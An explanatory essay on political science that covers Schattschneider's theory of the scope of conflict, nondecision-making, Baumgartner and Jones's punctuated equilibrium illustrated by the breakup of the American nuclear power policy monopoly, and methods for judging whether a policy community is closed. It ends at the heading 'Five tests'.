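# Expanding the Scope of Conflict to Break Closed Policy Communities

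## What the scope of a conflict is and why it matters

The scope of a conflict is who takes part in it and how many they are. Expanding the scope is a political strategy in which people who are losing a dispute draw in others who had no part in it, hoping that the newcomers will take their side. The idea comes from the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1892–1971). The strategy matters most where a small circle of officials, specialists and industry representatives makes policy while few outsiders watch. Such a circle is a closed policy community if its membership is small and stable, and its members agree on the basics and keep others out.

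A school board can work this way. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of graduate students' notes on his best-known book, quotes the book's example of a board of education president who said the board would keep holding its discussions behind closed doors and announce only the decisions. Suppose that board redraws the boundaries that determine which school a child attends. The members and the superintendent settle the matter among themselves, perhaps with a developer who has houses to sell. The parents who lose from the change hear about it afterwards. There may be hundreds of them, and they may care far more than anyone in the room did, but neither fact affected the decision. If they had been there, the board might have drawn a different line, or it might not have, since parents who gain from the new one could have come too.

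### Four ways a conflict can change

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association in September 1957, Schattschneider first proposed that fairly small changes in those four properties of a conflict can have large effects on who wins. He developed the argument in *The Semisovereign People* (1960).

Intensity is how strongly people feel about the matter. He thought American political organization had long rested on the assumption that the public was indifferent, so even a slight rise in public feeling could upset it. Visibility is how much of the conflict people can see. Bankers, druggists and importers watch the government closely because it carries out its policies through them, while most other people see it from a distance. His example was taxes. A government can collect a good deal of money painlessly if people hardly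 notice they are paying, so those who want lower spending try to make taxes more visible. Direction is where the line between the two sides runs. A fight between regions groups people differently from a fight between rich and poor, and a larger conflict can displace a smaller one by dividing people along a different line.

Schattschneider treated scope as the property likely to decide a conflict's outcome. If Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry steps in, the fight changes whatever Harry does, and it changes again with each further arrival. In passages from his 1960 book quoted by Wikisum, he adds that the audience is never really neutral, and that when a conflict doubles or quadruples in size, the newcomers are very unlikely to reinforce both sides equally. Anyone who predicts the result by comparing the original fighters will therefore probably be wrong.

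Schattschneider opened the address by saying that a point of view cannot be proved, and he offered illustrations but no data. Part of his thesis is close to true by definition, since adding people to a fight makes it a different fight. The stronger claim, that scope usually settles the outcome, is empirical, and he left it for others to test.

### Keeping a fight private and taking it public

If a dispute has few enough participants, everyone can count the forces on each side and knows the result in advance. The side that is ahead therefore has good reason to keep the fight among the original parties, which Schattschneider called the privatization of conflict. The losing side has reason to bring in the public and the government, which he called the socialization of conflict. He described pressure politics as what happens when the losers in a private conflict find their position intolerable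 and appeal to public authority for relief. Collective bargaining was one of his examples of socialization, because it turned what people had once seen as a private disagreement between one employer and one worker into a public matter.

Appeals to privacy, free enterprise, local control and economy in government tend to keep conflicts small, while appeals to equality, justice, free speech and the equal protection of the laws tend to enlarge them. People hold these ideas sincerely, but the ideas still affect who gets to take part, and so does procedure. Many of Schattschneider's contemporaries thought the separation of powers and a two-chamber legislature were antidemocratic because they slow decisions down. He disagreed, arguing that delay gives people time to agitate and so widen the fight. He also noticed that appealing to a public authority is useless if it has no power to act, which he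 thought partly explained campaigns to shrink the government.

Moving a dispute to a different level of government can greatly change its scope. In a calculation that Wikisum quotes from the book, a dispute that moves from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3.5 million multiplies its scope by 3,500. A group that calls in outsiders gives up some control over what the fight is about and may not like the result. After 1932, for example, the Democratic Party grew so fast that its old local organizations found themselves in conflict with the newcomers.

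### Issues that never reach a decision

But losers often have no fight to widen, because the institutions around them give their complaint nowhere to go. Schattschneider called this the mobilization of bias, meaning that institutions and organizations favour some conflicts and shut out others. As Schattschneider (1960) put it in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of the book, "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." He compared this to football, whose rules permit some kinds of violence and penalize others. The surest way to stop a conflict from growing is to provide no arena for it, which means no vote that anyone can call and no agency with the power to act.

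Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two political scientists at Bryn Mawr College, turned this remark into a criticism of how their colleagues measured power. The usual method was to collect important decisions and see who got their way, as Robert Dahl had done for the city of New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961). A citizens' commission there neither started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, which Dahl took as evidence that it had almost no power. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied that a record of decisions could not be used to distinguish a commission with almost no power from one so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would object to.

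A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named the missing part nondecision-making. It occurs when prevailing values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the instruments of force, alone or together, prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding to do nothing. A committee that votes to shelve a proposal has made a decision that others can attack, whereas in a nondecision no proposal reaches the committee.

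Their example was "Springdale", a small rural town studied by the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman. The school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders came from the professions. Nobody had ruled against them, and a researcher who went through the town's decisions would have found no trace of the dispute.

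Nondecisions are hard to study because nobody can observe something that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible but argued that a researcher can still find the grievance and the rules and values that stand in its way. Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the concept confuses covert control by particular people with a general bias in the system, and that it draws researchers into the minutiae of political action. The first objection seems right, and it matters in practice because a challenger who mistakes an inherited rule for a conspiracy will look for culprits instead of trying to change the rule. Silence alone is also weak evidence of a nondecision, since people who say nothing may be content. The Springdale case is persuasive because it has both a recorded grievance and an identifiable barrier.

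Rules can also favor one side in a contest that does reach a vote. *The Nature of Political Power*, a textbook chapter from Salt Lake Community College, describes a hypothetical bill to tax very large estates that fails in the US Senate by 44 votes to 56. Opponents can use the filibuster to block a bill that lacks 60 votes, so the supporters were sixteen votes short, rather than the seven they would have needed for a simple majority.

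Sympathetic outsiders are of little use to someone trying to widen a conflict until they have some way to influence the outcome. But a bias that works silently becomes somewhat easier to challenge once people have to defend it aloud. Bachrach and Baratz were thinking of the demands of Black Americans in the South, which had recently become a public issue. They expected defenders of the old arrangement in such cases to use its rules and values openly and deliberately against the challengers, which would put the arrangement itself at risk.

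### When widening works and when it backfires

The invented numbers below illustrate the arithmetic behind the strategy. The example assumes that every person has equal weight and the larger side wins.

Suppose twelve insiders decide the rules for an industry. Nine side with the industry and three, the challengers, want stricter rules, so the challengers lose 9 to 3 as long as no one else takes part. If thirty more people join, and twenty of them back the challengers while ten back the industry, the challengers lead 23 to 19, even though none of the original twelve has changed sides.

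More generally, let *n* people join, and let a share *p* of them back the challengers. The challengers then have 3 + *pn* supporters and the industry has 9 + (1 − *p*)*n*. The challengers lead when

3 + *pn* > 9 + (1 − *p*)*n*,

which simplifies to

***n*(2*p* − 1) > 6.**

The 6 on the right is the industry's original lead. The term 2*p* − 1 is the average net number of votes each newcomer adds to the challengers' side, counting opponents as negative. If two-thirds of the newcomers support the challengers, each adds a third of a vote on average, so eighteen newcomers produce a tie and thirty give the challengers a lead of four. If only 51% support them, a tie takes 300 newcomers.

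If *p* is exactly one half, the industry stays six ahead however many people join. Below one half, 2*p* − 1 is negative, and each newcomer increases the challengers' deficit on average. If the thirty newcomers had split 10 to 20 against the challengers, the count would have been 13 to 29, and the deficit would have grown from six to sixteen. The challengers' share of the total would have risen from 25% to 31%, but that helps only where a minority can block a decision. Schattschneider's advice that a side losing in private should appeal outward therefore applies only if that side has reason to think that enough people will respond and that most of them will agree with it.

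Real participants do not have equal weight, since a commissioner can vote and a worried citizen can only write a letter. If each newcomer counts for half as much as an insider, the thirty friendly newcomers produce a net gain of five. The challengers need more than six, so they still lose. The industry will also respond to its opponents' recruiting, and it can lower *p* by bringing in people of its own.

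### The terms for what moves the numbers

Later researchers built on Schattschneider's account, above all Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who introduced the terms "policy monopoly" and "punctuated equilibrium" to the field in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Four terms more basic than these correspond fairly well to parts of the example.

The twelve insiders form a policy subsystem, the people and bodies that regularly deal with one policy area. Subsystems can be open or closed, and a closed one is called a closed policy community. Salience is how much an issue matters to the public at a given time, and it mainly affects how many people join the conflict. Which side they take depends heavily on the policy image, the mix of facts and feelings through which people commonly understand a policy. A power station can make people think of cheap electricity or of an accident,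 and a newcomer who thinks first of an accident will probably not side with the operator. A venue is an institution with authority to decide the issue, such as an agency, a legislature or a court. The venue affects whose support counts, how much it counts, and how large a majority the challengers need.

A serious objection to the thesis concerns venue. Readers of Schattschneider have usually taken him to mean that local politics shuts people out and national politics lets them in. Miller (2007), in *The Representational Biases of Federalism*, challenged this reading and argued that which venues are open to which interests is an empirical question. For example, a residents' group that can fill a city council chamber may have nobody to send to the capital, where trade associations keep permanent staff. Moving the dispute to the national level would then bring in more territory and more people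 but give the residents a smaller part in it.

Schattschneider's own work supports this. According to Wikisum's summary, he thought that business dominated the pressure groups and that people with low incomes went largely unrepresented, which is why he put his hopes in competitive political parties. His factor of 3,500 counts the people who could take part, and the number who actually do may be tiny. The inequality above still holds under Miller's objection, but nobody can assume that a higher level of government means a larger *n* or a more favorable *p*. Both have to come from evidence about who takes part in a particular venue, and on which side.

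Challengers who want to expand a conflict first need to find out whether a closed community really governs their issue, since they may be losing for some other reason. Next they identify who is on each side and who has not yet taken one. Then they try to change the policy's image, win attention, and choose a venue that can act on that attention. They have to keep the public engaged when a bigger conflict draws its attention away. Last, they need rules, institutions and new insiders that will keep the change in place after most people have stopped paying attention. People who want to contain the conflict can resist at every step, and they usually have the advantage of already taking part in the decisions.

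## How a closed policy community forms and breaks: American nuclear power

American civilian nuclear power is the standard example of a closed policy community that formed, controlled policy for about two decades and then broke up. Baumgartner and Jones analyzed it more fully than any other issue in their 1993 book, which follows eight American policies through the twentieth century. According to their proposal for that book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), Americans in 1955 were convinced that atomic electricity would be too cheap to meter, but two decades later they were just as convinced that it was dangerous, risky and somehow devious.

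### Why policies stay still and then jump

Baumgartner and Jones argue that most policies barely change for years while a few change a great deal in a short time, and that a shortage of attention explains both patterns. They call this explanation punctuated-equilibrium theory, a name taken from evolutionary biology.

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, start from Herbert Simon's observation that people can consciously attend to only about one thing at a time. Congress and the president are similarly limited and take up prominent issues one or a few at a time, which is known as serial processing. Government leaves each of the thousands of other issues to its own policy subsystem, and the subsystems all work at the same time, which is known as parallel processing. This saves a great deal of effort, but hardly anyone outside a subsystem sees what happens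 inside it.

A policy monopoly is a subsystem that one interest dominates. It rests on an institution that limits who can take part, and on an image that ties the policy to values most people share, such as economic progress. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Cairney (2011) adds that insiders tend to describe their subject as dull, technical or already solved, so outsiders see no reason to take part or feel unqualified to do so. The result is negative feedback, in which any push away from the present policy sets off a response that cancels most of it. For example, a complaint about safety goes to officials who already believe the product is safe, and they adjust a test or a form and leave the rest alone.

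Pressure can build for a long time under this arrangement, and a change in the policy's image usually releases it. Most policies have good and bad sides, and people tend to look at one side at a time, so someone who starts looking at the other side may come to support the opposite policy without acquiring new values. A new image also gives other institutions a reason to claim the issue. For example, a judge who would never rule on reactor engineering may be willing to rule on whether an agency considered water pollution.

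From then on, feedback can be positive, with each change making the next one larger. A critical hearing leads to news coverage, which prompts a second committee to hold its own hearing, and people who had given up on the issue start to organize. The newcomers may then rewrite the rules and create new agencies, which stay in place after the public loses interest. Policy settles into a new routine under different people.

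### The uranium triangle

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946. Several committees in each chamber share jurisdiction over most subjects, but the Joint Committee had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear matters in both chambers. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes it as the only permanent joint committee of modern times with power over legislation.

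The commission had to develop nuclear weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and regulate the safety of the reactors it was promoting. An official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety regulation, acknowledges that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. After Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, the electric utilities became the third partner. The title of Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) comes from "iron triangle", an older term for a stable alliance of an agency, a congressional committee and an interest group, each of which supplies something the others need.

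*The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1982) reports that the partners made many basic decisions behind closed doors and announced them afterwards, a practice Schattschneider's school board president had also defended. Anyone who objected to a reactor had to take the matter to the agency promoting it, and a member of Congress who agreed had to get past the Joint Committee. Few people tried to do either as long as they associated nuclear power with expertise and progress.

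### How the monopoly lost control

The first opposition was local. Residents fought proposed reactors at Bodega Bay in northern California and at Ravenswood in New York City, and both utilities gave up after the AEC's staff indicated that a license was unlikely. The opponents won but came away distrusting the commission, which they thought secretive and too quick to dismiss safety concerns. Some of them built lasting organizations. According to Benson, one Californian activist was soon denouncing "the tyranny of scientific priesthood", a criticism that treated the industry's best asset, its expertise, as a problem for democracy.

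Then some of the experts changed sides. From 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of the AEC's own Livermore laboratory argued in articles, books and testimony that the small amounts of radioactivity reactors release in normal operation would cause cancers and genetic damage. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* records that the AEC retreated in 1971 and proposed stricter limits on these releases. Residents who had been able to answer the commission's scientists only with their own worries could now cite other scientists.

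They entered through licensing hearings. The Atomic Energy Act let interested parties apply to "intervene" in a case, which meant becoming a party to it with the right to raise objections. The practice spread quickly. In the sample of licensing cases that Cohen (1979) compiled in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, 11 of the 27 construction permits the AEC issued in 1967 and 1968 had no intervenor. From 1971 through 1976, only 2 of 49 permits went uncontested.

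The conflict then moved to the courts. A new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions, and local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the AEC for failing to comply. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in their favor. It held that the commission had to write its own environmental impact statement for each reactor rather than rely on the utility's, and that it had to consider all environmental harm, including harm unrelated to radiation. Licensing stopped for eighteen months while the AEC adapted.

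The commission could have appealed further, but a month after the ruling President Nixon appointed James Schlesinger, an economist, as its chairman. He replaced Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had worked on the wartime bomb project. Schlesinger helped persuade the commission to accept the decision, and that October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political battles. Nixon did not appoint him under pressure from a large group of opponents, and without the appointment the court's ruling might have had less effect.

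In January 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC opened hearings on emergency core cooling, the system that keeps a reactor from overheating in an accident. The hearings lasted eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Participants included three states, the four main reactor manufacturers and an alliance of sixty private organizations. Activists charged that the AEC had intimidated its own engineers who had doubts, and the national coverage did lasting harm to the commission.

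Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975. Several longtime members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy retired or lost their seats in 1976. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among committees less friendly to the industry.

State governments became important last. A few had intervened in the 1960s, mostly over the heating of rivers and lakes, but Benson finds that ideology began to predict state involvement only after Calvert Cliffs, when liberal states filed far more documents in the hearings on operating licenses. Through the 1980s, when activists had largely moved on to opposing nuclear weapons, states kept fighting over waste, electricity rates and emergency plans. New York State and Suffolk County opposed the Shoreham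 reactor, arguing that nobody could evacuate Long Island.

Baumgartner and Jones tracked the same reversal by coding articles in the *Readers' Guide* (an index to American magazines) and the *New York Times*, along with records of congressional hearings. Press coverage went from largely favorable to largely critical, and hearings became more frequent and more hostile as other committees took up the subject. Lichter described the same trend in hearings in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*. A separate thirteen-year study by his research center found mainly negative coverage in seven large news outlets (reported in the *Los Angeles Times*, 1994).

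Most Americans with an opinion, however, still sided with the nuclear industry when the monopoly collapsed. In 1971, 58% of Americans said they would accept a nuclear plant in their own community. Just before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, supporters of building more plants still led opponents by 53% to 29%, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* (1985), and opponents became a majority only after the accident. The claim that Americans had firmly turned against nuclear power by 1975 is therefore too strong.

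If newcomers had joined the fight at random, only about 35% of those who took a side would have backed the challengers, and the challengers would have fallen further behind. But the newcomers were self-selected, and they went to institutions where the number of supporters mattered little. A lawsuit, for example, needs only one plaintiff with a good argument. The challengers did not need a majority of the country because they widened the conflict enough to reach judges, commissioners and committee chairmen.

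The institutions they left behind have lasted half a century but are now under strain. Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC* lists new legislation, an executive order and a Supreme Court decision confirming that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Eric Burlison, chairing a U.S. House hearing, said that the NRC must now rule on reactor applications within eighteen months. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) studied the sweeping revision of licensing rules now under way and warned that it could reduce public confidence in the NRC's independence.

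### What the intervenors achieved

Cohen's thesis is the best early attempt to measure the effects of public participation. She coded the published decisions for 116 reactors whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974, recording who intervened, what they objected to and how the licensing board ruled. Her "major intervenors" were organized private groups with money and lawyers. A full intervention could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and groups that went without lawyers fared badly. In one 1974 case, a Carolina group agreed to a faster type of hearing and then discovered that the rules excluded the journal articles on radiation it had collected.

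Even the major intervenors nearly always lost in formal rulings. The boards granted a change with a major effect on the plant for four of the issues these intervenors raised, or 4%. Two of these rulings forced utilities to install cooling towers, and the other two concerned procedure. Individuals and states acting without a major group won no such change. In Benson's data, regulators rejected no reactor outright, and every application that failed did so because the utility withdrew it.

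Time was another matter. Cohen used regression, a method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to explain how long each utility waited for its construction permit. A 1966 applicant that met no intervenors could expect to wait about 18 months, and a major intervenor added about 12. The kind of objection mattered more than the mere presence of an objector:

| Objection | Added delay (months) | Standard error |
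|---|---|---|
| Safety in emergencies | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Quality control, evacuation and security plans | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Environmental review | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Procedure | −1.0 | 3.7 |

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. The estimate for procedural objections is indistinguishable from zero, which counts against the common complaint that opponents delayed reactors with legal tricks.

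The result for emergencies is odd, because the boards ruled all of those objections out of order. The objectors were challenging the AEC's general regulations, and a board could only decide whether a particular plant complied with them. Cohen's explanation is that the commission had never settled how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable. Independent estimates of that risk differed by many orders of magnitude, so the staff investigated further when someone raised the subject, even though the objection had no legal standing.

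Cohen estimated that each month of delay raised construction costs by a little under 1%. That came to about 10% for a typical major intervention and nearly 16% where emergency safety was at issue, although her introduction gives 10% as the upper limit. These figures are shaky, partly because most of the plants were unfinished and she had to rely on the utilities' forecasts of their costs. Opponents also chose which plants to fight, and they may have picked the ones with real problems, which would have taken longer anyway. Benson quotes another version of her analysis, also from 1979, that puts the delay from accident-safety objections at 11 months instead of 18.

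Benson's own data show the same broad pattern. Construction permits took an average of 14 months if the AEC issued them before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 33 months if the utility applied after it, though waiting times had begun to rise in the late 1960s. He also found that reactors whose operating licenses took 1% longer to review later reported about 0.4% fewer safety incidents. Benson says his methods cannot establish cause, but the association makes it harder to dismiss the delay as pure waste.

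### How much did costs and demand matter?

The industry also collapsed. US utilities ordered 231 reactors through 1974, 15 more after that, and none after 1977 (Delmas and Heiman 2001, *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*). Between 1970 and 1989 they cancelled 134 units. Economics explains the decline more simply than the protests do. Researchers generally agree that high construction costs and falling demand for electricity contributed to it between 1972 and 1982. A reactor took between 4 and 16 years to build, so a utility had to guess how much power its customers would want a decade later. When the forecasts dropped and interest rates rose, many half-built plants no longer made sense, with or without protests.

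The timing supports this explanation. In Cohen's sample, utilities filed 37 of the 116 applications in 1973 and 1974, after the Calvert Cliffs decision and the start of the core cooling hearings. If the wider conflict had been enough to deter them, they should have stopped sooner. Three Mile Island cannot explain the end of new orders either, since the last one came two years before the accident. Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer in Toledo, Ohio, compared activists like himself to gnats around a giant's head and thought the industry had collapsed under its own weight.

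But costs were not independent of politics. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a 2016 study by Lovering and colleagues of reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and later finished. The median cost of these reactors was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and the study attributed the increase to physical rebuilding rather than financing. Treating rising costs and political conflict as rival explanations therefore counts some of the conflict's effects as evidence for the cost explanation.

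Delmas and Heiman try to separate the two by comparing the United States with France, which had a large anti-nuclear movement but cancelled only two reactors and eventually got more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power. They argue that access explains the different outcomes. In their model of the American system, an agency proposes a policy, Congress changes it to something it can accept, and the courts interpret the result, knowing that Congress will overturn a decision that goes too far. Once activists had divided Congress and moved it toward their side, judges could rule against the industry without fear of being overruled. French activists had no comparable access to the courts, and strong party discipline kept parliament in line with the ministries.

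This is plausible, but the two countries differ in many ways. France had a single state-owned utility that built reactors in series to a few standard designs, while each American utility ordered its own. In his book on the industry's collapse, Campbell emphasizes this lack of standardization and the AEC's failure to work out a reactor safety policy. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from courts and how much from engineering.

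Baumgartner and Jones's claim is about who influences nuclear policy, which is narrower than a claim about the fate of the industry. Hudson's *Subsystem collapse* quotes their 1991 article, which defines the term as a reorganization that lets interests unfriendly to an industry intrude on its policy in critical ways. That certainly happened to nuclear power between 1971 and 1977, and the widened conflict is the best explanation for it. The end of new reactor orders was a separate event, and costs and demand probably did more than the conflict to cause it.

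### Looking for bursts in budgets

One case can be a fluke, so Baumgartner, Jones and their collaborators looked for the same pattern in government spending. If officials adjusted each program smoothly as circumstances changed, the yearly percentage changes in spending should form a normal distribution, or bell curve. If attention is scarce and institutions resist change, there should be many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more very large ones than in a bell curve. Statisticians call such a distribution leptokurtic and its ends "fat tails".

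Kurtosis is the usual measure of this. Take each value's distance from the mean, average the fourth powers of those distances, and divide by the square of the variance (the average squared distance):

**kurtosis = average of (*x* − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (*x* − mean)²]²**

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, so rare large changes increase it greatly.

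Suppose a program's budget grows by 2% in each of nine years and by 80% in the tenth. The mean is 9.8%, so nine values lie 7.8 points below it and one lies 70.2 points above. The average squared distance from the mean is 547.56, and the average fourth power of the distance is about 2,431,900. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average squared distance, which is about 8.1 here. It would still be 8.1 if the budget had grown by only 3% in the tenth year, because kurtosis measures the shape of a distribution, not its scale. A high value means that some changes were large compared with the rest, but they may still have been trivial in dollars.

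Baumgartner and colleagues applied this reasoning to 60 categories of US federal spending from fiscal years 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The distribution had a tall, thin peak, weak shoulders and fat tails. It was far from normal even when they fitted the bell curve without the most extreme 5% of values. By 2006, every study of public budgets they knew of had found the same shape, in American states, Texas school districts, Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium.

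This is strong evidence that budgets move in bursts, and against the older view that they change only in small steps. It does very little to explain why the bursts happen. A war, a recession or a new president's priorities can produce a jump without any outsider breaking into a subsystem. Pooling unlike programs can also produce fat tails without any bursts. If changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points in half the programs and 20 points in the other half, around the same mean, the combined distribution has a kurtosis of about 5.9.

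Changes in French ministries' budgets have much the same fat-tailed distribution as changes in American ones, even though Delmas and Heiman found French institutions closed to nuclear opponents. This makes it harder to read the fat tails as a sign of widened conflict. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly say that the theory needs a broader basis than American pluralism.

Evidence about attention comes closer to identifying the cause. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. But the researchers could not tell which of the three had driven the others, and crime itself was also rising.

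### Missing entrepreneurs and stubborn monopolies

Shockley criticizes the theory for leaving out entrepreneurs, the people who notice an opening and put their own time, money and reputation into using it. Someone has to act to change an image, for example by filing a lawsuit. Baumgartner and colleagues do mention policy entrepreneurs, and say that America's many venues give them more chances to try again, but they do not explain who becomes one or why some succeed. The nuclear case suggests that this gap is real. Gofman and Tamplin risked their standing at an AEC-funded laboratory, and Schlesinger changed the commission's direction within months of arriving. A theory about attention can explain why they found an audience in 1971, but not why they acted.

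Michael Givel raised a more damaging problem in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Limbo* (2006), a study of tobacco policy in the American states from 1990 to 2003. Health advocates mobilized on a large scale, tobacco already had a poor image, and each of the fifty states offered its own set of venues. The theory's conditions for change seemed to be present, yet the industry mobilized in return and kept its hold on state policy, even though Baumgartner and Jones had counted tobacco among the policy monopolies that collapsed.

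Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that, under it, wide attention is necessary for a large change but does not guarantee one, since reform often fails at the point of decision. A monopoly can also lose control nationally and keep it in state capitals. But if a successful mobilization confirms the theory and a failed one is compatible with it, then neither result tests it. Baumgartner and colleagues also concede that they cannot predict when a burst of change will come or how it will end. Anyone planning a campaign can use the theory to identify what usually has to happen, but not to estimate the odds of success.

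Expanding the scope of conflict also does not guarantee which way policy will move. Baumgartner and colleagues cite Virginie Guiraudon's research on immigration policy in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where taking the debate to a wider electorate did not necessarily help the migrants. When immigrants' rights groups won in national courts instead, their opponents took the issue to the European Union and weakened those victories.

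## How to tell whether a policy community is closed

The nuclear monopoly is easy to recognize in hindsight, but people who are losing a dispute today have to judge from outside. Being ignored by officials is poor evidence that a policy community is closed, since open ones ignore people too. Political scientists have argued since the 1930s about how closed American policymaking is, and most of what a test needs can be drawn from their methods, including the ones that misled them.

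### From iron triangles to issue networks

In 1939 Ernest Griffith advised anyone who wanted to understand Washington to study its "whirlpools". He meant the legislators, administrators, lobbyists and scholars who worked on one problem and had more real dealings with each other than with the rest of their own institutions (passage quoted in Hayes, *Iron Triangles*, 2009). J. Leiper Freeman studied such a group around the Bureau of Indian Affairs and called it a policy subsystem. The journalist Douglass Cater wrote in *Power in Washington* (1964) of "subgovernments", alliances of officials, members of Congress and interested outsiders that resisted anyone who tried to overrule them.

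This picture developed into the iron triangle model. In it, a congressional committee gives an agency money and powers, the agency runs its programs to suit an interest group, and the group helps the committee's members win reelection, so none of them has much reason to let anyone else in.

In *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, Hugh Heclo (1978) argued that this idea was "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". He pointed out that it rested largely on early studies of agriculture, water and public works, and argued that issue networks had grown up around newer policies. An issue network is a large, shifting set of people linked by their knowledge of an issue, with no one in control. Anyone willing to watch, read, talk and try to act on the problem can join, and it is almost impossible to say where the network ends.

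Heclo's best example was President Carter's energy plan. Experts close to the conservation movement drafted it and largely bypassed the economists, which led to last-minute amendments. Once the plan reached Congress, tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups that wanted jobs all joined the debate, and nobody could turn them into a coalition. Heclo thought such networks lay on top of the triangles and made them less predictable, but would not replace them. He argued from examples and did not count how many policy areas had changed.

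### Open to experts, remote from everyone else

Heclo was uneasy about the networks he described. People gain standing in them by finding complications and challenging accepted views, so they have little reason to simplify a choice, reach agreement or stop arguing. Their leaders learn to be tentative, which does not inspire confidence. Ordinary citizens who hear experts contradict each other may end up believing none of them.

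Heclo cited a University of Michigan survey in which the share of Americans who thought that quite a few of the people running the government did not know what they were doing rose from 28% in 1964 to 52% in 1976. Those years included the Vietnam War and Watergate, so the figures are weak evidence that issue networks caused the rise, and Heclo conceded that many factors were at work. He is more convincing when he observes that presidential appointees speak to one association after another but almost never have to listen to an ordinary member of the public. A network of three hundred specialists can therefore argue freely about a policy without including the people it affects.

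### Counting groups and mapping acquaintances

After Carter complained in his farewell address about the power of special interests, Gais, Peterson and Walker (1984) examined whether closed subgovernments were to blame in *Interest Groups, Iron Triangles and Representative Institutions in American National Government*. They noted that the concept came from research on the years before and shortly after the Second World War. Congress had since changed. The House Agriculture Committee, for example, was the most conservative committee in the House in the 1960s. By 1980 it was close to the middle of the chamber, and a Democrat from Brooklyn chaired its subcommittee on consumers and nutrition.

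*The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker 1983) reports a survey of national associations. Walker sent questionnaires to 913 groups in 1980 and 1981 and got 564 usable replies. Of these, 179 came from groups whose members worked mainly in profit-making business, 201 from groups in government and the nonprofit sector, and 67 from groups that mixed the two. The other 117 came from citizen groups that anyone could join, which have no place in the classic triangle.

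The survey left out corporations and labor unions. This is a large gap, because Salisbury (1984) argued that institutions such as corporations and local governments, rather than membership groups, dominate the representation of interests in Washington. A count of associations can therefore overstate the variety of interests an official meets.

John Heinz, Edward Laumann, Robert Nelson and Robert Salisbury looked instead at who knew whom. They interviewed more than 300 interest groups, 800 lobbyists and 300 government officials in agriculture, energy, health and labor policy, according to the American Bar Foundation's summary of *The Hollow Core* (1993). Heinz (2011) reports in *Lawyers' Professional and Political Networks Compared* that in 1983 and 1984 the researchers showed 776 Washington representatives a list of 72 prominent ones, 18 from each policy area, and asked which of them would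 take the trouble to help briefly without a fee. The median respondent picked three, and 22% picked nobody.

The researchers then mapped prominent people, placing two close together if the same respondents knew them both. The middle of the map was empty, though brokers would have appeared there if a few of them had held the system together. Even Clark Clifford, a famous Washington lawyer who had advised several presidents, appeared among the people who shared his clients' interests.

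Ties among the prominent people followed a similar pattern. In energy policy, they formed three clusters: producers and pipelines, nuclear and public power, and oil distributors and utilities. The researchers measured density, the number of ties people reported divided by the number possible. For example, the four people in the nuclear cluster could each have named all five in the distributors' cluster, for 20 possible ties. They named two, a density of 10%. Density was 65% to 79% within clusters and at most 29% between them. In labor policy, the union representatives reported only 5% of their possible ties with management.

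These maps left out government officials, who might have been the missing brokers. A later study of criminal justice in Chicago weakens that explanation, because it also found an empty center even though 152 of its 211 respondents were officials. But Heinz warns that the result depends on where researchers draw the boundary. When he and his colleagues studied only conservative and libertarian lawyers, they found a clear core. An empty center also doesn't prove that a community is open, because union and management lobbyists could jointly keep everyone else out while barely speaking to each other.

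A much larger dataset helps to explain why scholars disagreed. In *The two worlds of lobbying*, LaPira, Thomas and Baumgartner (2014) used 248,543 disclosure reports from 1998 to 2008 to link 78 issue areas through the lobbyists who worked in more than one of them. Only 12 areas were ever part of the busy core. The category that includes nuclear power was in the core for nine of the eleven years. The other 66 areas, among them banking and finance, stayed on the periphery, where lobbyists tend to be more specialized. Scholars who studied taxes or health care therefore saw many participants, while those who studied a single industry's regulations could easily find only a few. A peripheral area is not necessarily closed, but a policy community can stay closed more easily there.

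### Five tests

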